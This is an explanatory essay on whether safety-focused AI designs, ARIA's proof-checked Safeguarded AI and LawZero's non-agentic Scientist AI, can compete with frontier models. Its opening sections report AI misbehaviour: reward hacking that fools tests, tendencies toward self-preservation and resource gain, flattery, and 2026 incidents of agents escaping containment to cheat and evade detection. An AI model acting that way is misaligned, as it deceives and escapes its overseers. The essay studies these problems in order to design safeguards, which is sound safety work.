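# Can AI designs chosen for safety compete with scaled frontier models?

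## What are these bets, and what would count as competing?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, trained with very large amounts of computing power. Examples from late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their developers sell different products and talk about safety to different degrees, but they use the same basic method. They train a large neural network to predict text, then train it further by trial and error until it can carry out tasks by itself.

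A few groups are building AI in ways that differ from the dominant recipe because they expect the results to be safer. Each effort is a paradigm bet, meaning an investment in an alternative approach before anyone knows whether it works at scale. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, which pairs AI with explicit mathematical models and proofs. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit, is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and is meant to have no goals of its own. Whether either can compete with frontier models depends a good deal on what "compete" means.

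### How developers build a frontier model

The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and adjusts the network, passage by passage, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. Nothing in this stage rewards truth as such. The network improves at continuing a physics paper, a forum quarrel or a sales pitch, whichever comes up. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes this as learning to imitate what humans write, and says it already yields more encyclopedic knowledge than any individual has. (Bengio is a Turing Award winner and the founder of LawZero, so he is a party to the dispute as well as a guide to it.)

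The next stage is reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs or actions that earned a high reward. Bengio divides it into three kinds. In reasoning training, the model works through a checkable problem in a private chain of thought before answering, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right. In agentic training, the model works with software tools and people, and the reward depends on finishing the task. Alignment training rewards behavior that human raters approve of, or that an AI system trained to predict their judgments scores highly.

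Customers then use the finished model as an agent. An agentic system chooses actions to reach goals, while a non-agentic system only answers questions or makes predictions. An agent might, for example, edit a company's code, run the tests and try again when they fail.

### Why the recipe might produce goals nobody chose

The worry about this recipe starts with pretraining. People wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, and a network that reproduces the patterns in their writing also reproduces some of those goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing.

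*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that reinforcement learning adds to the problem. Goal misspecification means that the stated goal allows readings its designers did not intend. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever its program passes the tests earns the same reward for a program that merely fools them. Goal misgeneralization means that the model learns a different goal that happens to produce the right behavior in training, so the difference shows only after release. This can happen even when the designers specify the goal perfectly.

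Staying in operation and gaining control over resources help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding effective actions will tend toward both, whatever it was trained for. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the overall result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified.

This argument seems very strong for flattery. Raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear, training rewards what raters prefer, and models flatter. The causal chain is longer for the more alarming behavior. Bengio points to incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection, but he presents his causal explanation as a set of hypotheses. The incidents show that the recipe, as companies now practice it, can produce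 such behavior, but not that every version of it would.

Much of the disagreement is about that gap. In an interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Bengio argues that companies are playing cat and mouse, patching one bad behavior after another in models that can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Someone who thinks the patches can keep up has little reason to change how the models are built.

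### The two designs

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David "davidad" Dalrymple launched it as programme director and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, has taken over from him. In the original design, people write a world model (an explicit description of how some part of the world behaves) and a specification of acceptable outcomes. An AI's plan goes ahead only if a verifier, a program that checks proofs, confirms that the plan meets the specification within the model. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) recounts that the first aim was to show this working in safety-critical industries and so build a consensus that powerful AI should only operate behind such a "gatekeeper". The programme has since narrowed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025)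 that he dropped a plan to fund a dedicated team for specialised AI because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme now builds open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce verified software and models, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives cybersecurity as the first use. The remaining bet is on how people check an AI's work, and no longer includes a new way of training the AI.

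Bengio launched LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, in June 2025 after an incubation at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in frontier models, and it chose nonprofit status to insulate the work from market and government pressure. The trained core of the design, the Predictor, returns a probability that a statement is true in a given context, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. LawZero's research page states the premise that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how it should go. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues listed three uses: a tool for human scientists, a guardrail that checks the actions of untrusted agents, and a safer instrument for AI research itself. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced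 that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

Laboratories such as Anthropic do a great deal of safety work, but on models built with standard methods, so they are not betting on a different paradigm.

### Four ways to compete

The people behind both programmes have described several ambitions, and a design could achieve one while failing at the rest, so it helps to distinguish four.

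1. Replacement. The design equals frontier models in general capability, and people use it in their place. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI might even reason better than current models, because a model that recovers the causal structure of the world should cope better with unfamiliar situations.
2. Safer agents. The design powers agents that are slightly worse or dearer than the best ones, and buyers accept the loss. Bengio's proposed route is to ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe, and to choose actions on that basis.
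3. Guardrail. Other companies keep their own frontier models and add the safer design as a check, which estimates the probability of harm from a proposed action and blocks the action above a threshold.
4. High-assurance niches. The design wins in narrow fields where buyers need strong evidence that a system won't fail. ARIA names secure software and hardware, energy grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design.

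Kokotajlo (2020) helps to show how much these differ. *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how cheaply someone can build and run it) and date (how soon it arrives). Sometimes one of the three decides the outcome. Kokotajlo writes that in a scenario where AI progress suddenly becomes explosive, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

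Replacing frontier models requires all three at once, in competition with the best-funded companies in the field. A niche product faces an easier comparison, since its rival may be an ordinary AI system with a human checking every step. Being late also matters less for a niche product, at least until ordinary models become reliable enough that nobody wants the extra assurance.

A guardrail has a narrower job than an agent because it only has to judge whether an action would cause harm, and needs no skill at carrying out tasks. But it must understand what it is judging. If a frontier agent proposes a change to a complicated piece of software, a guardrail that can't follow the code can predict little about what the change would cause. It could block everything it fails to understand, but then the agent would get little done. So the guardrail has to improve as frontier models do, even if checking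 a plan turns out to be easier than devising one.

The two programmes have been moving in opposite directions on this list. ARIA began with a gate for powerful AI in general and has settled on tools and a niche for now. LawZero began with a non-agentic system for science and oversight, and Bengio now also wants to build agents from it. He told 80,000 Hours that "the world is demanding" agents.

### The safety tax

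A safety tax is the capability, money or time a user gives up by choosing a safer design over the ordinary one. Researchers more often call it an "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces that phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra compute the safer model needs, when in use, to match the ordinary model. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent.

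Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output therefore costs $16. A safer model could have the same prices but make more mistakes.

- If the user must run every job twice and keep the better result, each job costs $32, and the tax is 100 percent.
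- If nine jobs in ten go fine the first time and the tenth needs four runs, the average cost is 0.9 × $16 + 0.1 × $64 = $20.80, and the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gets 40 percent for the same case, because he counts all four runs as extra when the ordinary model would have needed one of them.)

Thirty percent comes to about $1.75 million a year for a firm with 1,000 such jobs a day, and Leike thinks even 10 percent could be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch between models so easily. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways.

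The tax can also be negative. Human evaluators preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes an honest predictor will be a better product. But InstructGPT was a cheap addition to an existing model, costing 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, by Leike's rough guess. Developers of a design that needs its own pretraining have to pay for a new base model before they can measure the design's performance.

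The acceptable tax can be much higher for AI that doesn't have to compete in a market. Leike gives the example of using AI to do safety research. If that work would ordinarily cost 1 percent of the budget for the next AI system, a tax of 1,000 percent raises it to 11 percent, which a developer might well accept. Scientist AI could therefore be viable in its proposed role as a research instrument even with a tax that would rule it out as a commercial agent.

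### The bar in late 2026

The nonprofit METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human needs for the same task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports these lengths for software work: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain (METR's range runs from 5 to 66 hours), partly because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

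Newer evidence supports this. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It also beat most purpose-built robot-control systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

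The same models are much weaker where nobody can check success automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work done at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

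This unevenness affects the two bets differently. Formal proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, so ARIA's tools stand to benefit from the skills that frontier models are acquiring fastest. Scientist AI is meant to be good at weighing uncertain claims, which is closer to where frontier models are weak. That weakness gives Scientist AI an opening, but it is not yet evidence that Scientist AI does better.

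The standard for competing is also rising quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigated progress inside Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if task length only doubles every four months, as in METR's original trend, a design that matches Fable 5.2 in November 2027 will face rivals that can complete tasks about eight times as long.

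## How would a world model with a verifier work, and how far can it reach?

Safeguarded AI belongs to a family of designs that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Bengio is one of the paper's 17 authors, and the group includes an early version of his proposal in the family.

They start from the limits of testing. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got past its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests that find no serious failure may have missed one, and they are even less informative if the AI can recognise them. For safety-critical systems, the group wants a positive, quantitative argument that harm is unlikely, closer to what regulators ask for with aircraft and nuclear plants.

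### From a proposal to a running system

The full process has five steps.

1. People write the world model, usually with AI help. It can leave a quantity open where nobody knows its value.
2. People write the specification. Ideally the public would have a say in how much risk it allows.
3. An AI proposes a controller, meaning a rule that turns observations into actions. It also supplies a certificate, a piece of mathematics showing that the controller meets the specification within the world model.
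4. The verifier checks the certificate and accepts or rejects the controller.
5. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If the two come apart, the monitor hands over to a simpler backup controller. Switching everything off isn't always an option, since a self-driving car on a motorway still needs something to steer it.

Nobody has to trust the AI in step 3. Finding a valid proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes only 300 lines of Python. An AI can write both the controller and the proof as long as it can't alter the checker, because even a very intelligent system can't prove something false.

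The AI might still pick, from several valid controllers, one that serves a hidden purpose. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the AI can only provide that solution or decline. Few engineering problems have only one solution, though, so she falls back on limiting how much information the AI's choice can carry.

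The guarantee itself fits on one line. Let M be the set of world models that people consider possible, π the controller, and T the end of the period that the guarantee covers. Then:

P(harm before T | π, m) ≤ δ, for every model m in M

The left side is the probability of harm if model m is correct and controller π is in charge. On the right, δ is the largest risk people have agreed to accept, which can be zero. The bound has to hold for the worst model in the set, so nobody needs to decide which model is most likely. This lets the framework deal with uncertainty for which there are no reliable odds.

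Some harm happens whatever an AI does. Storms cut off power, for example, even when a grid controller makes no mistakes. Ammann's thesis for the ARIA programme therefore allows specifications that compare the risk of the AI's actions with the risk of doing nothing.

### A water tank with a certificate

An invented example shows what the verifier checks. A town's water tank spills when the level passes 10 metres. Once a minute, a controller reads a gauge and switches a pump on or off. The world model consists of four assumptions:

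- The pump adds 0.5 metres a minute when it is on and nothing when it is off.
- The town draws between 0 and 0.3 metres a minute, with no odds given within that range.
- The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres.
- Nothing else adds or removes water.

The specification is that the level never passes 10 metres. An AI proposes to run the pump whenever the gauge shows less than 9 metres. It also provides a barrier certificate, a boundary that the system starts inside and can never cross, with all the harmful states on the far side. Here the boundary is a true level of 9.7 metres. Engineers would write it as B(x) = x − 9.7, where x is the true level and B is zero or negative inside the boundary. The verifier then checks three conditions.

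1. The system starts inside. The level is 5 metres at the start, so B = −4.7.
2. Every harmful state is outside. If x is above 10, B is above 0.3.
3. No single step leads from inside to outside. If the pump is on, the gauge shows less than 9 metres, so the true level is below 9.2. A minute later it is below 9.7, even if nobody has drawn any water. If the pump is off, the level can't rise.

Since no single step crosses the boundary, no sequence of steps does either. The verifier has therefore ruled out a crossing in every later minute by checking one minute of operation, without simulating the rest. The probability of a spill is zero for every pattern of demand that the model allows.

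If the AI had proposed to run the pump up to a reading of 9.6 metres, no valid certificate would exist. The gauge could show 9.5 when the true level was 9.7, and one more minute of pumping could bring the level to 10.2.

The proof covers much less than a resident might assume. A controller that never ran the pump would also satisfy the specification, but the town would run out of water, so the specification also needs a minimum water level. The AI's controller would meet a minimum of 1 metre, because the pump supplies water faster than the town uses it. The specification doesn't cover water quality, so poisoned water would still satisfy it. If the pump jams on, the first assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

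The monitor catches some of these failures. If the gauge shows 8.0 metres with the pump on, the model allows a next reading between 7.8 and 8.9. A reading of 9.2 would mean that an assumption was false, and the monitor would switch to a backup that cuts the pump's power and opens a drain. But if the gauge drifts so that it reads a further centimetre too low each minute, the error looks just like slightly higher demand, and the monitor does not act. After an hour and a half the gauge reads 0.9 metres too low, and the pump can run until the tank spills.

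Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a model that may be wrong. If the model's chance of error is at most ε per step, a controller proved to meet its specification in the model will meet it in practice for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 100,000 per minute for the tank, the guaranteed probability is 98.6 percent for a day but only 65 percent for 30 days. An engineer has to estimate ε, and no verifier can check that estimate.

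The group suggests short deployments, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. This makes each proof easier, but it reduces the total risk only if somebody also uses the new data to correct the model.

A neural network that nobody knows how to analyse could schedule the same tank's pump to run when electricity is cheap. Nobody would need to prove anything about the network if a gate let it run the pump only when the gauge shows 9.3 metres or less, because the true level would then be at most 9.5 and a minute of pumping couldn't take it past 10. Ammann's reply to critics describes a general version, the "black-box simplex architecture". The gate checks only that a cautious backup controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving the black-box controller safe.

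### What engineers have verified, and what it cost

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software or hardware, is decades old. Its best-known product is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which among other things keeps programs apart). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and a proof of about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The team spent another nine person-years improving its tools.

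The result runs at a practical speed. On a standard test of passing messages between programs, seL4 took 227 processor cycles, and an unverified kernel took 206. Fisher and colleagues compiled similar figures for eight verified systems, including these five:

| System | Size in lines | Person-years | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 10% slower on the message test |
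| CompCert, compiler for the C language | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 | Its output runs 7% or 12% slower than that of the standard gcc compiler, depending on gcc's settings |
| FSCQ, file system | 24,000 of code and proof | Under 5 | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified system |
| CertiKOS, hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| RockSalt, browser sandbox | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 | Faster than Google's own checker |

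The ratio of proof to code ranges from about 9 to 1 for CertiKOS to 100 to 1 for RockSalt, and it doesn't simply rise with size. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more effort than CompCert. A correct compiler is easy to define because its output must mean the same as its input, while a full specification of a kernel is long. A compiler also divides neatly into stages that engineers can verify separately, unlike a microkernel.

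The HACMS programme tested whether such components could protect a whole vehicle. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it in three 18-month phases. First, a "Red Team" of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

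Researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, with languages and tools that rule out whole classes of bugs. They proved, among other things, that the aircraft would ignore any message without valid credentials. The Red Team got another six weeks and the new source code, but failed to break in.

The second phase is more relevant to AI. The team put seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The kernel divided the computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system with an unverified camera program. This time the Red Team started with full control of the Linux side. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't get out of their partition or disturb the flight. On the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

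These are very good results for software, and they came from attacks on real aircraft. But DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and an enemy could still jam the radio.

CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, shows how a system with a proof can still fail. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs in 2011, including a few in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time found no wrong output from the verified part. A more capable attacker has no advantage against a valid proof, but it will be better at finding false assumptions that the proof depends on.

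### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The HACMS researchers proved properties of code, but they didn't prove that a helicopter would stay in the air. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that supporters of guaranteed safe AI badly underestimate this difference.

Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software. They had no proof that the physical landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only roughly a fifth of the risk to software.

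Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't make something harmful. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state, and he notes that a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

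Ammann replies that a model can be safe to rely on without being precise. But it needs to be sound, meaning that whatever really happens falls within what it allows. The tank model set limits on the town's demand without predicting it.

She applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it in. They wouldn't have to simulate a body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, a drawback she accepts.

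This answers the claim that a full simulation is necessary, but doesn't show that the smaller task is feasible. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals in biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The protein test also covers only one route to harm. Somebody can use DNA to encode a toxin or, as Dickson points out, insert it directly into a human cell.

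A wider model is more likely to be sound, meaning that it contains the truth, but fewer controllers will pass verification. Suppose the tank's engineers allow for rain adding up to 0.1 metres a minute for any length of time. The level can then rise even with the pump off and nobody drawing water, so no pump schedule can be proved safe and the town has to build a drain.

The problem is worst with people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model a person as a set of possible behaviours and to require safety for all of them. If the set includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, a car that meets this requirement could hardly drive down a busy street. Engineers can narrow the set, but then the guarantee holds only if pedestrians stay within it.

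Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good models must be possible, because an AI could only be a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and it could only do that in a world predictable enough to model. This seems too quick, because a verifier has to account for everything that might follow from every action it permits, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. They reply more convincingly that all safety methods rest on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least sets them out where a regulator can dispute them.

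Tegmark and Omohundro go much further and call proof the only path to controllable superhuman AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in all models of a formal system can be proved in that system. If a safety property can't be proved, they argue, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. They propose computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof of compliance.

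The argument works inside the formal system, but it can't show that the system describes the actual chip. An AI clever enough to find the one unproved case could also look for a physical effect that the model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro know this, and list provable detection of physical tampering among the problems still to solve. Their argument does establish that a proof with a few explicit assumptions is better protection against a very capable adversary than a long record of passed tests.

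Dickson also asks how a buyer, even with a flawless proof about a DNA synthesiser, would know that the machine on the bench is the one in the proof. Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, though her 2026 programme thesis still lists the question among its open challenges.

### Nobody has a formula for harm

It is easy to specify that a tank mustn't spill, but most people would rather have an AI that doesn't harm anyone, and that is harder to specify. Bengio and his co-authors concede in the 2024 paper that "harm" is vague and that people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been harmed.

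They do offer a definition to start from. Each outcome gets a score between 0 and 1, and a default score represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a navigation app picks a route that scores 0.7 when another scores 0.9. The app has harmed the driver if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6. Choosing the scores and the default still requires answering all the difficult moral questions. The paper says that applying the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

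A measurable stand-in for harm may not help either. Hospital admissions, for example, track injuries fairly well until a system has a reason to keep admissions low, which it can do by making hospitals harder to get into. Systems that are better at planning need more exact specifications.

The usual reply is to specify less. Ammann wants specifications to define the states a system must avoid, rather than everything people value. Omohundro likewise argues that if people can choose coarse but precise criteria, a formal gatekeeper between the AI and the machinery it controls can enforce them. Engineers can also specify how a whole system should behave when they can't specify its parts. For example, it's feasible to define "doesn't hit anything" mathematically for a self-driving car, even though nobody can define "correctly recognises a pedestrian" that way.

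This works well for collisions, overloaded power lines and stolen passwords, but not for advice, because whether a chatbot's answer hurts somebody depends on who reads it and what they do next. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots. Bengio's guardrail doesn't need a formula, because, as he told 80,000 Hours, a predicted probability of harm is enough to block an action, but a small program can no longer check that prediction.

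### Proof effort grows with the system

Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size". Fisher and colleagues report that in 2017 the tools that give the strongest guarantees could handle programs of up to roughly 100,000 lines and required people with PhD-level training. They cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. Large neural networks are even harder to verify because they don't break down into parts with separate jobs that an engineer could check one at a time.

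Part of this objection comes from a misunderstanding of Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding how an arbitrary program will behave, and some people have inferred that nobody can verify an advanced AI. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can write particular ones with verification in mind. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though there is no general procedure for proving mathematical statements.

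There are three replies to the practical part of the objection. The first is to verify only the part of a system that everything else depends on, and HACMS is evidence for it. In that project, seL4 isolated the quadcopter's camera program, so bugs in that program didn't endanger the rest of the system.

Another option is to check weaker properties. Facebook's tool Infer checks each change to the company's code in less than 10 minutes, but only for a couple of common types of bug. That may be as much checking as anyone will pay for in an app that changes every day.

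The third is that AI can do the work. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that AI models could already write code with a valid proof in 82 percent of attempts in the programming language Dafny, but in only 27 percent in Lean. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but much less with models and specifications, and that serious help with those would come only with superintelligence, when it would be too late. He may have been too pessimistic about the timing, but he was right that models and specifications are the harder part. *KerSpecGen*, a 2025 paper on using language models to help specify operating-system kernels, describes writing specifications as a bottleneck for seL4 and all its successors. Even if proofs come to take almost no effort, people will still have to decide what to prove and check that the model fits the world.

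Dalrymple and colleagues expect the safety tax to fall over time because developers could reuse a good specification for each new AI system, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests every time. This is plausible for a power grid, which changes slowly, but less so for software that its owners keep rewriting.

### Where the design can compete

The approach best suits narrow applications that need high assurance. In her reply to critics, Ammann recommends it for fields that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, like the grids and supply chains on ARIA's list. Buyers in some safety-critical industries already pay for lengthy certification. Fisher and colleagues think part of this money could go to verification instead, possibly at a lower total cost. For such a buyer, a 10 percent loss of speed is a minor drawback, and the alternative may be to use no AI.

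In the same niches, the design can produce safer agents. For example, the network that schedules the town's pump looks for savings while the gate keeps the tank from overflowing. The gate reduces performance by an amount that depends on how cautious the world model is. An agent that handles a company's email can't be given a comparable limit, because nobody can write down which emails are harmful.

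The approach can serve as a guardrail for frontier models in general by containing them. A verified kernel could hold an agent as securely as seL4 held the Red Team, which would be very valuable given that agents escaped their test environments in 2026. But containment only limits what an agent can reach. If the agent is allowed to send people code or advice, containment doesn't prevent the code or advice from being bad. A gatekeeper that judged every action of a general-purpose AI, as ARIA first hoped for, would need a formula for harm, which nobody has.

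The design isn't really a candidate to replace frontier models, because it is a way to use a capable AI that somebody has to build first. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written verified software, but thinks that anyone who offered it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Ammann counters that many narrow applications produced by the same process could add up to something quite general. They could, but each new field would need its own world model and specification, with experts to check them, while the user of a frontier model can just type a request.

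## How would a non-agentic predictor work, and what has been proved about it?

Scientist AI uses a neural network's estimate of harm instead of ARIA's written specification and proof, so LawZero has to show that its training would produce a network whose estimates people can trust.

LawZero's fullest attempt to describe a non-agentic predictor is the July 2026 version of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In it, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the system, which LawZero has not yet built, and prove some results about any system that meets them.

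### Tagging who said what

In ordinary pretraining, a false claim that appears often enough becomes a likely continuation. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, start from the observation that even a false statement contains something true, namely that somebody made it. LawZero plans to rewrite the training data on that basis, giving every record one of two forms:

- A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source and date. One example is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true, although the claim inside it is false.
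- A factual statement records a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven theorem.

Nearly everything people write becomes a communication act. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a certain person said hello.

The factual form is rare, but the design doesn't work without it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it hardly matters which truths the data contain, because they are there to teach the network a form in which people can later ask questions. A user can then ask whether the Earth is flat, and not just what somebody would say about it. Most of the examples are theorems and program outputs, and LawZero hopes that the network will learn to apply the form to politics and psychology, where verified facts are scarce. To help with this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record has somebody claiming X, the hidden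 statements that the system uses to explain the record include one about whether X is true.

The line between factual statements and communication acts isn't settled. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the July paper classifies published scientific theories as communication acts. Training takes factual statements as true, so whoever sorts the records decides which claims the system treats as certain. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference.

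### A thousand people can be wrong

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. LawZero's example is the statement that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. Training moves Q towards a target called the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

P₀ is the prior, the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data, which gives more weight to simpler explanations. D_n is the dataset of n tagged records. Once someone has chosen the prior and the data, the rules of probability determine the answer to every question, regardless of whether anyone approves of it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports a probability close to this answer. The answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

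An invented example shows why the predictor needn't assign a high probability to a claim just because many people make it. A thousand people in a town wrongly post that the tap water contains dangerous amounts of lead. Before the posts, the probability of dangerous lead is 1 in 20, so the odds are 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

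It would be careless to treat every post as independent evidence. If each post is twice as likely when the water is bad, ten posts would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability that the water is bad to 98 percent. The other 990 posts would make it nearly certain.

But people copy each other. Suppose a wave of such posts follows 90 percent of real contaminations, and a rumour sets one off in 30 percent of towns with safe water. The whole wave is then one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3.

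1. After the posts, the odds are 1/19 × 3 = 3/19, which is a probability of 14 percent.
2. A water test then gives a low reading. This happens 2 percent of the time when there is dangerous lead and 98 percent of the time when there isn't. The odds become 3/19 × 2/98 = 3/931, or about 0.3 percent.

Ten thousand more posts copied from the first thousand would change almost nothing. The tags alone don't achieve this, because the network also has to learn that the posts share a cause. LawZero expects training to find such causes because they explain the data more simply. For example, a single hidden statement, that a rumour is going round, accounts for all the posts. If training doesn't find the shared cause, the Predictor will make the careless calculation.

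It's unclear how much this adds. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that current models don't say the Earth is flat either. Bengio agreed, but said they do pick up errors and prejudices that most people share.

### The Explainer

There are too many hidden statements to consider, so a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few that seem relevant. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to them. In the water example, before the test, the Explainer might propose that a factory upstream has spilled lead. If the Predictor gives a spill a probability of 10 percent, and puts the chance of dangerous lead at 95 percent with a spill and 5 percent without one, the overall chance of dangerous lead is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14 percent. Training penalises the network when its probabilities for related statements aren't consistent in this way.

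Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter how creative or misleading the Explainer's proposals are, because the Predictor evaluates all of them. They compare this to a trusted verifier checking the work of an untrusted mathematical prover. ARIA's original design handles an untrusted AI in the same way. But unlike ARIA's verifier, the Predictor is a huge neural network, so its trustworthiness needs a separate argument.

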